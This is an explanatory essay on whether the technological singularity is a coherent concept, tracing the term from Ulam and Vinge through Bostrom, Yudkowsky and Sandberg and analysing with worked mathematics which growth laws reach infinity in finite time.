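# Whether a technological singularity is a well-defined idea

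## Where the term comes from and what it has been used to mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future time at which technology advances so fast, or machines become so much more intelligent than people, that human life afterwards has little in common with life before. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers began applying the word to technology in the second half of the twentieth century. Futurists, philosophers and AI researchers then adopted it and changed its meaning.

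Many people explain the singularity with a graph of progress over time. The line stays almost flat for most of history, then bends upwards until it is vertical or nearly vertical. The Australian writer Damien Broderick named his 1997 book about the singularity *The Spike* after that shape. The graph is easy to remember, but it may not define anything definite enough to predict. A truly vertical line would mean that some amount of progress took no time at all. "Nearly vertical" is less absurd, but it has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how close to vertical the line must be, and on which graph.

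The people who introduced the term mostly meant something other than the graph.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

John von Neumann was a Hungarian-American mathematician who did early work on game theory and computing. In a memorial article, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs in their familiar form could not go on. That sentence is the only record of the conversation, and Ulam did not say when it took place or who chose the word. He treated acceleration as a sign that the singularity was approaching. The singularity itself was a break in human affairs, and he attached no particular speed to it.

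In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could build a still better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Later writers connected this idea with the word "singularity", which does not appear in the passage they quote from him.

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, brought the word and the idea together. He told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. The earliest printed example in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry comes from a short piece he wrote for *Omni* in January 1983. Vinge calls that piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*.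 He wrote in *Omni* that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The comparison rests on the fact that nobody can see into a black hole. Vinge was concerned partly as a novelist, and complained that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

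Ten years later, Vinge (1993) developed the idea more fully in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. The paper named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", computer networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought "singularity" a fair name because the event would be "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he gave his reason more briefly, saying that things beyond that point are "completely unknowable".

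In the 1993 paper, Vinge expected progress to become much more rapid once superhuman minds were driving it, and he spoke of "an exponential runaway". But he treated the speed as a consequence of those minds. He noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without superhuman minds, there would be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. On this view, even very rapid progress would not be a singularity without them.

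Other writers soon emphasized the speed of change. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes Marc Stiegler, who in 1989 described Vinge's singularity in the magazine *Analog* as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms people. Stiegler's version can be measured against the human capacity to keep up, but people differ in that capacity and would reach his singularity at different dates. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, then centred his argument on accelerating progress in an essay of 2001 and a book of 2005. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each advance speeds up the next. By 2011 a writer in the *New Yorker* was describing "the Singularity" as Kurzweil's name for the moment when machine intelligence matches or passes human intelligence.

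The dictionary defines the singularity as the point at which innovation radically transforms society, especially the point at which artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence. This definition doesn't include steepness. Specialists now largely use narrower terms. According to AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, people have used "singularity" inconsistently and AI alignment researchers no longer use it much.

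### Attempts to sort the meanings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the most useful early attempt to separate the term's possible meanings in 1998, during an online discussion of Vinge's paper among a group of writers. His comment, reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), distinguishes three. Verticality is "a point in time at which the speed of technological development becomes extremely great". Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. Unpredictability is a point in time beyond which nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

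Bostrom wrote that Vinge seemed to believe that progress would become extremely fast, that superhuman AI would arrive, and that people could not predict what would follow, but that Vinge had not made clear whether all three were part of the definition. If the first two happened but people could predict a good deal about what followed, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether there had been one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people do not talk past one another.

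Bostrom was right that no fact about the future depends on the choice of word. But anyone who chooses Verticality still has to define it, and "extremely great" is not a condition that anybody could check. Bostrom imagined, for example, a world with mature nanotechnology, meaning machines that assemble goods molecule by molecule, but without superintelligence. Progress there would be very fast by present standards, but he did not think there would be a singularity, because the design problems would be huge and several years would pass before nanotechnology made most things. He evidently considered a transformation of manufacturing within several years too slow, but he did not say how fast it would have to be.

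Vinge replied in the same discussion that he considered Verticality just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. So Vinge, who popularized the term "singularity", did not use it to mean the vertical curve.

Defining the singularity by unpredictability raises a different kind of problem, which Bostrom (1997) had already pointed out in a message headed *Re: Black Goo* to a correspondent who used the word in that sense. If the singularity is the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, then whether it occurs depends on who is predicting and when. It would not occur for someone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, even if change had sped up immensely.

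A rival definition circulated among the Extropians, a group of technological optimists who took their name from a magazine founded in 1988. Their FAQ, part of which survives as *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, describes a feedback loop in which new technology supports a larger population, which then has more brains to invent the next technology. Fundamental limits such as the speed of light must eventually slow this loop. Progress must therefore be fastest at some time, which the FAQ calls the "singularity" because it happens only once.

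This definition is more precise than any of Bostrom's three. An S-shaped curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off towards a ceiling. Its steepest point is the inflexion point, where it stops bending upwards and starts bending downwards. On the logistic curve, the standard curve of this type, that point falls where the measure reaches half its ceiling. The slope there is finite and may be modest. The definition is also uninformative, because people could not be sure that they had passed the steepest point until progress had already slowed.

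Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a similar complaint in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He asked what makes the inflexion point interesting apart from its definition, and what would follow from reaching it. A school of thought, he argued, needs premises and conclusions as well as a definition. He found three schools that had them:

- Accelerating change: technology feeds on itself, so that change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect.
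- Event horizon: technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything people have known.
- Intelligence explosion: minds that can improve minds close a loop, in which greater intelligence goes into producing greater intelligence still.

None of these three moderate forms includes a vertical line, and Yudkowsky held that they support one another. Their strong forms tend to conflict. The strong form of accelerating change is that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely. Extending the present trend in computer chips to 2099 contradicts the strong event-horizon claim that nobody can predict what minds greater than human will do. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim that progress leaves the old trend behind once faster minds are responsible for it.

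A longer list comes from the computational neuroscientist Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, who found nine meanings in the literature. Five of them describe a course of growth:

- accelerating change;
- self-improving technology, where better tools speed up the making of better tools;
- the intelligence explosion;
- the complexity disaster, where growing interconnection brings higher payoffs along with more instability, until a crisis comes;
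- the inflexion point.

Another three concern an event, or a limit on what people can know:

- the emergence of superintelligence;
- the prediction horizon;
- a phase transition, meaning a shift to a new form of organisation, such as posthumans succeeding humans.

The remaining meaning is infinite progress, in which the rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in a finite time. Sandberg says that few people, if any, find this plausible. The one possible exception he names is the physicist Frank Tipler, who predicted an infinite amount of information at the end of a collapsing universe. Sandberg notes that even in Tipler's scenario, the inhabitants would never experience reaching the end, because their subjective time would go on without limit.

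In one of the models in Sandberg's survey, machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence without accelerating. Human intelligence stays constant, while machine intelligence starts far below it and rises in a straight line, reaching the human level on a definite date and then passing it. People might still feel that the change was sudden if they are bad at noticing differences between sub-human machines. An onlooker could reasonably call the crossing a singularity in the superintelligence sense.

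### What a singularity is in mathematics

Sandberg also complains that the name has misled people. Some critics wrongly assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, take that to mean an infinity, and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. But even a mathematical singularity need not involve an infinity.

A function has a singularity at a point where it stops being well behaved. Sometimes the function grows without limit near that point, as 1/*x* does when *x* shrinks towards zero from above. Other singularities involve no infinity. The absolute value of *x*, which is *x* with any minus sign removed, has a V-shaped graph whose slope jumps from −1 to +1 at the bottom. The function has no single slope there, but neither its value nor its slope is infinite anywhere. The graph of the cube root of *x* is vertical at *x* = 0, where the function's value is zero, so a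 vertical slope doesn't require an infinite value.

In his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge explains the term "singularity" by analogy with mathematics, as a place where some regularity is lost and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

The phrase "essential singularity" in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann is also a term in complex analysis, the theory of functions of complex numbers. It means a point near which a function approaches no limit, not even infinity. The usual example is e^(1/*z*) at *z* = 0. Along the negative numbers, this function falls smoothly towards zero as *z* approaches that point, so nothing on that path reveals the singularity. It is impossible to know whether von Neumann meant anything so exact. But Ulam wrote on the next page that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic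 continuation", which in mathematics means extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. Such an extension cannot pass through a singularity. Ulam did not connect the two remarks. If they do belong together, the essential singularity was the point beyond which history cannot be extrapolated, which is closer to Vinge's meaning than to a spike on a graph.

### Slope, growth rate and three kinds of growth

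Everyday talk of "accelerating" or "exponential" progress doesn't separate several different things, so the vertical picture needs more precise terms. The progress measure is the single quantity on the vertical axis, such as population, economic output or computing speed. The slope is how much the measure rises per unit of time. The growth rate is the slope divided by the measure's current level, usually given in per cent a year. An economy of 100 units that gains 2 units in a year has a slope of 2 and a growth rate of 2 per cent. An economy of 1,000 units that gains 10 units in a year has five times the slope but half the growth rate.

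Suppose three measures start at 100 and each grows at first by 1 per cent a year. In exponential growth the rate stays at 1 per cent, so the measure doubles about every 69 years. In double exponential growth the rate itself grows exponentially. In hyperbolic growth the rate rises in proportion to the level, so when the measure doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too. After *t* years, the measure is 100·e^(*t*/100) in the exponential case, 100·e^(e^(*t*/100) − 1) in the double exponential case and 100/(1 − *t*/100) in the hyperbolic case.

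| Year | Exponential: level | Exponential: slope | Double exponential: level | Double exponential: slope | Hyperbolic: level | Hyperbolic: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 165 | 1.6 | 191 | 3.2 | 200 | 4.0 |
| 90 | 246 | 2.5 | 430 | 10.6 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 99 | 269 | 2.7 | 543 | 14.6 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 272 | 2.7 | 557 | 15.2 | infinite | infinite |
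| 200 | 739 | 7.4 | 59,500 | 4,400 | – | – |

For the first fifty years, an observer with imperfect data might struggle to tell the double exponential measure from the hyperbolic one, since they reach 191 and 200 at year 50. After that they diverge. The hyperbolic measure takes 50 years to double from 100 to 200, then 25 years to reach 400, then 12.5 years to reach 800. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit in before year 100. The formula reaches infinity at that date, and the growth it describes cannot continue past it, so the last row has no hyperbolic entries. Such a date is called a finite-time singularity, or blow-up.

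There is no such date in the exponential columns. The slope keeps rising because the level does, but the growth rate is the same 1 per cent in year 200 as in year 0, and no year is special in the formula. Vinge's "exponential runaway" is therefore a loose expression if "runaway" means that something breaks down at a particular time. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil's equations lead to double exponential growth, but even that has a finite level and slope at every date.

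## What "arbitrarily close to vertical" can mean

Neither exponential nor double exponential growth is ever vertical, so someone who still wants to define the singularity by the shape of the curve could say that progress will become arbitrarily close to vertical. This can mean several different things about a curve, even though "arbitrarily close" has an exact meaning in mathematics and so seems to avoid the vagueness of "nearly vertical". An ordinary savings account would satisfy one of these meanings if it earned interest for ever.

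### How mathematicians use the phrase

Mathematicians say that the numbers 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on come arbitrarily close to zero. They mean that for any positive distance anyone chooses, some number in the sequence is closer to zero than that. If the distance is a thousandth, for example, 1/1,001 is close enough. The phrase describes the sequence as a whole and not any single number in it, since each number is a definite distance from zero and the next one is closer.

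On a graph, closeness to vertical is an angle. If one year and one unit of the progress measure take up the same length on the paper, a slope of 57 units a year is about one degree short of vertical, and a slope of 573 is about a tenth of a degree short. Every angle, however small, corresponds to some slope, so a curve comes arbitrarily close to vertical if its slope has no upper limit.

If the slope of a curve at some moment is finite, the curve is a definite angle short of vertical there, so no single moment can be arbitrarily close to vertical. "The moment when progress becomes arbitrarily close to vertical" must therefore describe a stretch of the curve, and it matters whether that stretch can go on forever or must end by some date.

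The order of "for every" and "there is" changes the claim. "For every number, there is a larger number" is true, because the larger number can depend on the first. "There is a number larger than every number" is false, because a single number would have to be larger than all of them. Similarly, "for every steepness, there is a date by which the curve has exceeded it" allows a later date for each greater steepness, while "there is a date by which the curve has exceeded every steepness" requires one date for all of them.

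### Three readings

Let *x*(*t*) be the level of the progress measure *t* years from now, and let *x*′(*t*) be its slope. The growth rate is then *x*′(*t*)/*x*(*t*). "Steepness" could mean the slope or the growth rate, so each reading of "arbitrarily close to vertical" has two versions.

| Reading | If steepness is slope | If steepness is growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual | For every number *M*, there is a time *t* at which *x*′(*t*) > *M* | For every number *M*, there is a time *t* at which *x*′(*t*)/*x*(*t*) > *M* |
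| Fixed-date | There is a date *T* such that, for every number *M*, *x*′(*t*) > *M* at some time *t* before *T* | There is a date *T* such that, for every number *M*, *x*′(*t*)/*x*(*t*) > *M* at some time *t* before *T* |
| Threshold | For one stated number *M*₀, there is a time *t* at which *x*′(*t*) > *M*₀ | For one stated number *M*₀, there is a time *t* at which *x*′(*t*)/*x*(*t*) > *M*₀ |

A curve that satisfies the fixed-date reading also satisfies the eventual reading, and a curve that satisfies the eventual reading passes every threshold. Neither implication works in reverse.

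*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper about AI systems that help to build better AI systems, uses a slightly stronger condition than the fixed-date reading. It defines a singularity as a vertical asymptote, a vertical line that the curve approaches without reaching. The level of the measure must exceed every finite number before one particular date.

This condition is about the measure's level, whereas the fixed-date reading is about its steepness. A measure that goes to infinity by a fixed date must have an unbounded slope and an unbounded growth rate before then. If the slope stayed below some number until the date, the measure could gain only a finite amount in the time available, and if the growth rate did, the measure could multiply only by a finite factor. But an unbounded slope does not guarantee that the measure goes to infinity, as the cube-root curve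 below shows.

### Seven test curves

The exponential, double exponential and hyperbolic formulas in this table are the ones used earlier. They and the parabola all start at a level of 100 with a growth rate of 1 per cent. The S-curve also starts at 100, but grows at nearly 20 per cent a year until it nears a ceiling of one million.

| Curve and its level after *t* years | Eventual: slope | Eventual: growth rate | Fixed-date: slope | Fixed-date: growth rate | Thresholds exceeded |
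|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola: 100(1 + *t*/200)² | yes | no | no | no | every slope; growth rates below 1% |
| Exponential: 100·e^(*t*/100) | yes | no | no | no | every slope; growth rates below 1% |
| Double exponential: 100·e^(e^(*t*/100) − 1) | yes | yes | no | no | every slope and growth rate |
| Hyperbola: 100/(1 − *t*/100) | yes | yes | yes | yes | every slope and growth rate |
| Steep S-curve: 1,000,000/(1 + 9,999·e^(−*t*/5)) | no | no | no | no | slopes below 50,000; growth rates below about 20% |
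| Sudden jump: 100 before year 100, then 1,000 | no | no | no | no | none |
| Cube root: 100 + 10·∛(*t* − 100) | yes | yes | yes | yes | every slope and growth rate |

The eventual reading requires little when steepness means slope, as the parabola shows. Its slope starts at 1 unit per year and increases by 1 unit per year every two centuries, while its growth rate falls the whole time. Nobody would expect a singularity from such a curve, but its slope exceeds every number if it continues long enough. An exponential and the savings account qualify for the same reason.

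The S-curve fails the same test, although it would look more vertical than the parabola on a graph of the next century. It climbs from 100 to half a million in about 46 years, when it is rising by 50,000 units a year. The parabola takes about ten million years to become that steep. Under the eventual reading, the parabola still qualifies and the S-curve does not, because that reading sets no limit on how long a curve can take to steepen.

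The waiting times also show the difference between a date that moves and a date that stays put:

| Curve | Slope passes 10 | Slope passes 1,000 | Slope passes 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | year 1,800 | year 199,800 | about year 200 million |
| Exponential | year 230 | year 691 | year 1,382 |
| Double exponential | year 88 | year 181 | year 251 |
| Hyperbola | year 68.4 | year 96.8 | year 99.9 |

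On the first three curves, steeper slopes come later, with no limit on how late. The double exponential reaches them much sooner than the others, but there is no year by which it has exceeded every slope. The hyperbola reaches every slope before year 100.

The eventual reading is much harder to satisfy when it uses growth rate instead of slope. It excludes the parabola and the exponential, whose growth rates never rise above 1 per cent. The double exponential satisfies it, because its growth rate passes 100 per cent a year in year 461 and 10,000 per cent in year 921, and keeps rising. A measure whose growth rate passes every level and stays above it eventually overtakes every exponential, which is what *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* means by super-exponential growth. This version of the eventual reading therefore describes a real and unusual kind of growth, but it still doesn't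 identify a time.

The double exponential grows faster than exponentially without reaching infinity at any finite date, so the eventual and fixed-date readings of growth rate differ. Many recent models of AI improving AI assume that the slope is proportional to some power of the level. In those models, as the same paper points out, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date, so someone who has worked only with them could reasonably treat the two readings as the same.

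A sudden jump fails every test in the table, even though most plotting software would draw it as a vertical line at year 100. The slope is zero before and after the jump and undefined at the jump itself. One could repair the definition by using the average slope over short intervals instead. The measure gains 900 units across any interval that includes the jump, so a short enough interval gives an average slope above any chosen number, and the jump then satisfies the fixed-date reading. But a real change takes some time. If the measure took one day to rise from 100 to 1,000, its average slope that day would be about 330,000 units a year, which is steep but finite.

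The cube-root curve meets every condition of the fixed-date reading, but its level rises little. Its slope exceeds every number as year 100 approaches, and at year 100 the curve is vertical. The level is 90 a year before that date, 100 at the date, and 110 a year later. The slope exceeds 1,000 units a year for only about three hours and twenty minutes, during which the measure gains little more than 1 unit. An unbounded slope by a fixed date is therefore not enough for a dramatic event. Anyone who wants the fixed-date reading to mean that progress explodes has to add a condition about how much progress occurs, such as that the level exceeds every number.

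### The argument against the definition

Suppose somebody defines the singularity as the time when progress becomes arbitrarily close to vertical. The test curves support the following argument:

1. The definition either covers every steepness or refers to some particular steepness. If it covers every steepness, then either the date may be different for each one or a single date must do for all.
2. If the date may be different for each steepness, the definition gives the eventual reading. With slope, that is trivial, because a parabola and a savings account satisfy it. With growth rate, it describes a kind of growth and identifies no time.
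3. If a single date must do for all, the definition gives the fixed-date reading, and steepness must grow without bound before that date.
4. If the definition refers to a particular steepness, it gives the threshold reading. Somebody has to say which steepness, and "arbitrarily close to vertical" does not supply a number.
5. So the definition is too weak to identify a time, or it requires unbounded steepness in a finite time, or it is incomplete.

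One objection to the second premise is that the eventual reading is trivial only for formulas. Real growth may stop, and if it does, there is some number that the slope never exceeds. The objection is correct, so the eventual reading makes a substantial claim about the world. But the claim is that growth has no maximum speed, which could be true of a civilisation that sped up too gradually for anyone to notice. No finite record could confirm or refute it, because the record would contain only finite slopes and steeper growth might always come later.

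The fixed-date reading gives a defender an exact definition that identifies a date, but almost nobody seems to believe that the event it describes will occur. Like Sandberg, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* questions whether anyone working in the field expects the infinity to happen. Researchers who use such models typically expect them to stop matching reality before the date in the formula.

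The date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity may still be useful. A hyperbola can fit a process well for a long time, and the date then limits how long the process can continue in the same way. Sandberg likewise allows for models that fit current or near-future growth and later cease to apply. One could define the singularity as the date at which the best-fitting formula reaches infinity, which is definite once someone has chosen the data and the family of formulas. But that date is a property of the formula. Using it as a forecast means predicting that the present pattern will break down by then, and progress could speed up enormously before that or level off.

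Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten criticized the idea of a literal singularity in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He took a literal singularity to mean that the rate of improvement in machine intelligence becomes infinite at some point in the future. This is stronger than the fixed-date reading of growth rate, which requires the rate to exceed every number before the date but doesn't require it to be infinite at any moment. Felten argued that machine intelligence would have to outgrow every exponential, with a doubling time that "eventually goes to zero". He knew of no theoretical reason to expect this.

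A literal singularity requires the doubling times to add up to a finite total, and shrinking towards zero does not guarantee that. The hyperbola's doubling times keep halving, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. The double exponential's first four doublings take about 53, 34, 25 and 20 years, and its hundredth takes about one year. These times also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit. Felten evidently saw the distinction, because he added that "ordinary" super-exponential growth does not produce a singularity.

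Felten's other, weaker reason was that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that population growth had risen from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, then 0.1 and then 1 per cent. He thought almost every measure of human output showed the same pattern over a long enough period. If Christiano is right, Felten's claim is wrong, but the case against a literal singularity does not depend on that claim, since Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot keep increasing indefinitely.

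### Whether "vertical" was only a figure of speech

The best reply to the whole argument is that it takes a metaphor too literally. People who call a curve vertical usually mean that progress will be very fast. Felten himself treated the literal reading as a first step and then asked what else the singularity could be.

This is largely right about what people meant. Bostrom does not mention infinity when he describes Verticality, and Vinge wrote in the 1998 discussion that the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was probably that it suggests an infinity.

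A vague word can still be useful. Nobody can name the second at which night falls, but everyone can tell midnight from noon. Similarly, a world economy that doubles every day is growing very fast by any ordinary standard, while one that grows by 3 per cent a year is not. A forecast that growth will rise from 3 per cent a year to a doubling every day could therefore turn out true or false.

As a figure of speech, "arbitrarily close to vertical" means that progress passes some unspecified threshold of speed. The words "arbitrarily close" then add nothing, since the speaker cares only whether progress becomes fast enough, not whether it exceeds every possible steepness. A reader has to work out from context how fast is fast enough.

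In the 1998 discussion, Max More, a leading Extropian, expected progress to accelerate further, but not enough to put the curve "anywhere near the verticality needed for a Singularity". On the eventual reading of slope, his forecast would contradict itself, because progress that keeps accelerating at even a steady rate eventually exceeds every finite slope. On the fixed-date reading, his denial would be true but trivial, since nearly everyone agrees that progress will not become infinite. "Anywhere near" would also be an odd phrase, because every finite slope is infinitely far from an infinite one.

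The threshold reading makes sense of what More wrote. He was arguing against the assumption that everything changes within hours, days or at most a few weeks after superhuman intelligence arrives. He thought that enormous improvements in intelligence might instead take years, decades or even centuries, which he called rapid by historical standards but not a singularity. He reasoned that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations, and that physical changes would take time. So he seems to have had a threshold somewhere between a few weeks and a few years, though he did not say so or specify which quantity "the curve" showed.

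Bostrom's threshold seems to be similar, because he thought several years was too slow in his example of nanotechnology without superintelligence. Christiano's comment in reply to Felten suggests a much lower one. He asked whether growth could reach 10 per cent a year, or 100 per cent, and added that most people would count a very large increase in growth rates as a singularity. An economy that grows continuously at 10 per cent a year doubles in about seven years. If that is enough for Christiano, he would recognise a singularity where More and Bostrom might see only rapid progress, even if all three agreed on every fact about that world. Each use of the word is reasonable, and readers cannot tell which one applies to a forecast that mentions only verticality.

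Defining "vertical" as steeper than ever before avoids the need for a number, but it makes every moment on an accelerating curve vertical. Vinge made a stronger comparison. He wrote that people adapt by running simulations in their heads, several orders of magnitude faster than natural selection, and that machines could run such simulations faster still. The resulting speedup would "have the appearance" of verticality compared with the human phase. This claim concerns the ratio between two speeds, which one could in principle estimate, but it again requires a threshold, perhaps a factor of a thousand. It also implies that the arrival of human beings looked vertical compared with the evolution that came before, so a vertical stretch in this sense need not be unique.

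The importance of the missing number depends on the curve. On the hyperbola in the table, the growth rate reaches 10 per cent a year in year 90, 100 per cent in year 99 and 1,000 per cent about five weeks before year 100. Two people who set their thresholds at 10 and 1,000 per cent would therefore date the singularity less than ten years apart, and could reasonably consider the disagreement minor. On the double exponential, the growth rate reaches those three levels in years 230, 461 and 691, so their dates would be about 460 years apart. On the ordinary exponential, the growth rate stays at 1 per cent, so neither person would ever see a singularity.

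## Which growth laws reach infinity at a finite date

The fixed-date reading needs a process whose steepness grows without bound before some date. People who think such a process is possible usually appeal to feedback, meaning that the more there is of something, the faster it grows. Feedback alone is not enough, because a savings account also has it and its balance stays finite at every date. The outcome depends on how strongly the growth rate responds to the level. A growth law specifies this response by giving the slope of a measure at each level, which makes it possible to calculate whether and when the measure reaches infinity.

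### The simplest growth law

Let *P* be the level of a progress measure, with *P* = 1 today, and suppose that its slope is

*P*′ = *aP*^(1+*ε*)

where *a* and *ε* (the Greek letter epsilon) are fixed numbers. Dividing by *P* gives the growth rate, *aP*^*ε*. Since *P* starts at 1, *a* is the growth rate today. The number *ε* measures the extra feedback. If *ε* is 0, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If *ε* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever *P* doubles, which is the hyperbolic growth of the earlier tables. If *ε* is 0.1, a doubling of *P* raises the growth rate by only about 7 per cent, for example from 3 to 3.2 per cent a year.

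The solution takes three steps.

1. Turn the law upside down. The slope is the number of units gained per year, so one divided by the slope is the number of years per unit gained: d*t*/d*P* = *P*^(−1−*ε*)/*a*.
2. Add up those times from level 1 to level *P*. For *ε* above zero, the total is *t* = (1 − *P*^(−*ε*))/(*aε*).
3. Solve for *P*. This gives *P* = (1 − *aεt*)^(−1/*ε*).

In the second step, *P*^(−*ε*) shrinks towards zero as *P* grows, so the measure passes any given level, however high, before the date *T* = 1/(*aε*).

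With a growth rate today of 3 per cent a year, the dates are as follows.

| *ε* | Blow-up | Level halfway to blow-up | Level at which growth reaches 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | year 33 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | year 333 | 1,024 | 10 billion |
| 0.01 | year 3,333 | about 10^30 | 10^100 |
| 0 | never | – | never |

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec solved the same law with *a* set to 1 and said he was surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. He noted that as the exponent falls towards 1, the singularity recedes into the future "but never actually goes away".

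That is correct about the formula, but the last column of the table shows how much the measure may have to grow before its growth rate is ten times today's. A tenfold increase is enough when *ε* is 1, but when *ε* is 0.01 the measure has to multiply by 10^100, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A law with a very small *ε* would have to hold across a range that large before anyone noticed much acceleration, so its blow-up date has little bearing on any physical quantity.

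At every moment, the time left before blow-up is one divided by the product of *ε* and the current growth rate. A forecaster who trusted the law would therefore need only those two numbers. The growth rate is often easy to measure, but *ε* is not. If growth is 3% a year and *ε* is known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.2, the blow-up could be anywhere from 167 to 333 years away.

### A test for any growth law

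The growth rate of a real process need not follow a power of its level, so it helps to have a test that works for any law *P*′ = *f*(*P*). A small gain at level *P* takes a time of 1/*f*(*P*) per unit gained, and the time to reach infinity is the sum of these times over all levels from the present one upwards. That sum is the integral of 1/*f*(*P*) from the present level to infinity, and the measure reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when the integral is finite. The slope *f*(*P*) must also stay above zero the whole way, or the measure gets stuck. This is Osgood's test, named after the American mathematician William Osgood. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, calls it the blow-up condition.

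Under the law *P*′ = *P*, every doubling takes 0.69 units of time, so *P* never reaches infinity. Under *P*′ = *P*², starting from *P* = 1, the doublings take a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, which add up to 1, so *P* reaches infinity after 1 unit of time.

Moravec used laws of this more general kind to look for the border between growth that reaches infinity at a finite date and growth that does not. Sandberg's survey reports the main results. In the table, log is the natural logarithm, the measure *X* starts at 1, and its initial growth rate is 100 per cent per unit of time.

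| Growth law | Solution | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| *X*′ = *X* | exp(*t*) | never |
| *X*′ = *X*(1 + log *X*) | exp(exp(*t*) − 1) | never |
| *X*′ = *X*(1 + log² *X*) | exp(tan *t*) | at *t* = π/2, about 1.57 |
| *X*′ = *X*(1 + log *X*)² | exp(*t*/(1 − *t*)) | at *t* = 1 |
| *X*′ = *X*² | 1/(1 − *t*) | at *t* = 1 |

If the initial growth rate is 3 per cent a year instead, one unit of time is 33 years, and the law with log² *X* reaches infinity in year 52.

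These results are easier to follow in terms of *u* = log *X*, whose slope is the growth rate of *X*. The law *X*′ = *X*(1 + log *X*) becomes *u*′ = 1 + *u*, so *u* grows exponentially and *X*, the exponential of *u*, grows double exponentially. The law with the squared logarithm becomes *u*′ = 1 + *u*², which passes Osgood's test because the square makes the times for successive increases in *u* shrink fast enough to have a finite sum.

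Moravec then added more layers of logarithms to the law. Multiplying *X*(1 + log *X*) by 1 + log(1 + log *X*) gives a triple exponential, and another layer gives a quadruple one, but none of these becomes infinite at a finite date. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 brings the singularity back. The laws with and without a singularity can differ so little that nobody measures technology precisely enough to tell which kind a process follows.

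Worse, the measure that grows faster early on may be the one that never becomes infinite. Suppose that two measures start at 1 and grow at first by 3 per cent a year. One follows the double exponential law, with a growth rate of 3 per cent times (1 + log *X*), and never becomes infinite. The other follows the power law with *ε* at 0.1 and becomes infinite in year 333. When each has multiplied a thousandfold, the double exponential measure is growing by 24 per cent a year and the power-law measure by only 6 per cent. The power law has the lower growth rate at every level between 1 and about 5,000 trillion, which the double exponential measure passes in about year 120 and the power-law measure in about year 324.

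*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that returns over a finite range cannot settle whether a process will blow up, because Osgood's test depends on the growth law at every level up to infinity. Evidence of increasing returns still makes fast growth more likely, and it would settle the question if the law were known to be a power law. Knowing that would require understanding the mechanism.

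### Population and ideas

The best-known mechanism comes from the economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. He combined the idea that more people produce more inventions, which everyone can then use without using them up, with the assumption of the economist Thomas Malthus that technology limits how many people can live. Sandberg gives the model in three equations, where *L* is population, *A* is technology and *Y* is total output:

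- Output is *Y* = *Y*₀(*AL*)^(1−*α*), with *α* between 0 and 1. Doubling the population alone therefore less than doubles output.
- Output per person, *Y*/*L*, stays at a fixed subsistence level. Any improvement in technology goes into supporting more people, who are no richer than before.
- Technology grows according to *A*′ = *BLA*, where *B* is a constant. Its growth rate, *BL*, is proportional to the number of people.

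If output per person is fixed, then *L*^*α* must rise in proportion to *A*^(1−*α*). The growth rate of population is therefore (1−*α*)/*α* times the growth rate of technology. Putting in *BL* for the latter gives

*L*′ = [*B*(1−*α*)/*α*]·*L*²

Under the simple growth law with *ε* = 1, a population now growing by 0.1 per cent a year would reach infinity in a thousand years if nothing else changed.

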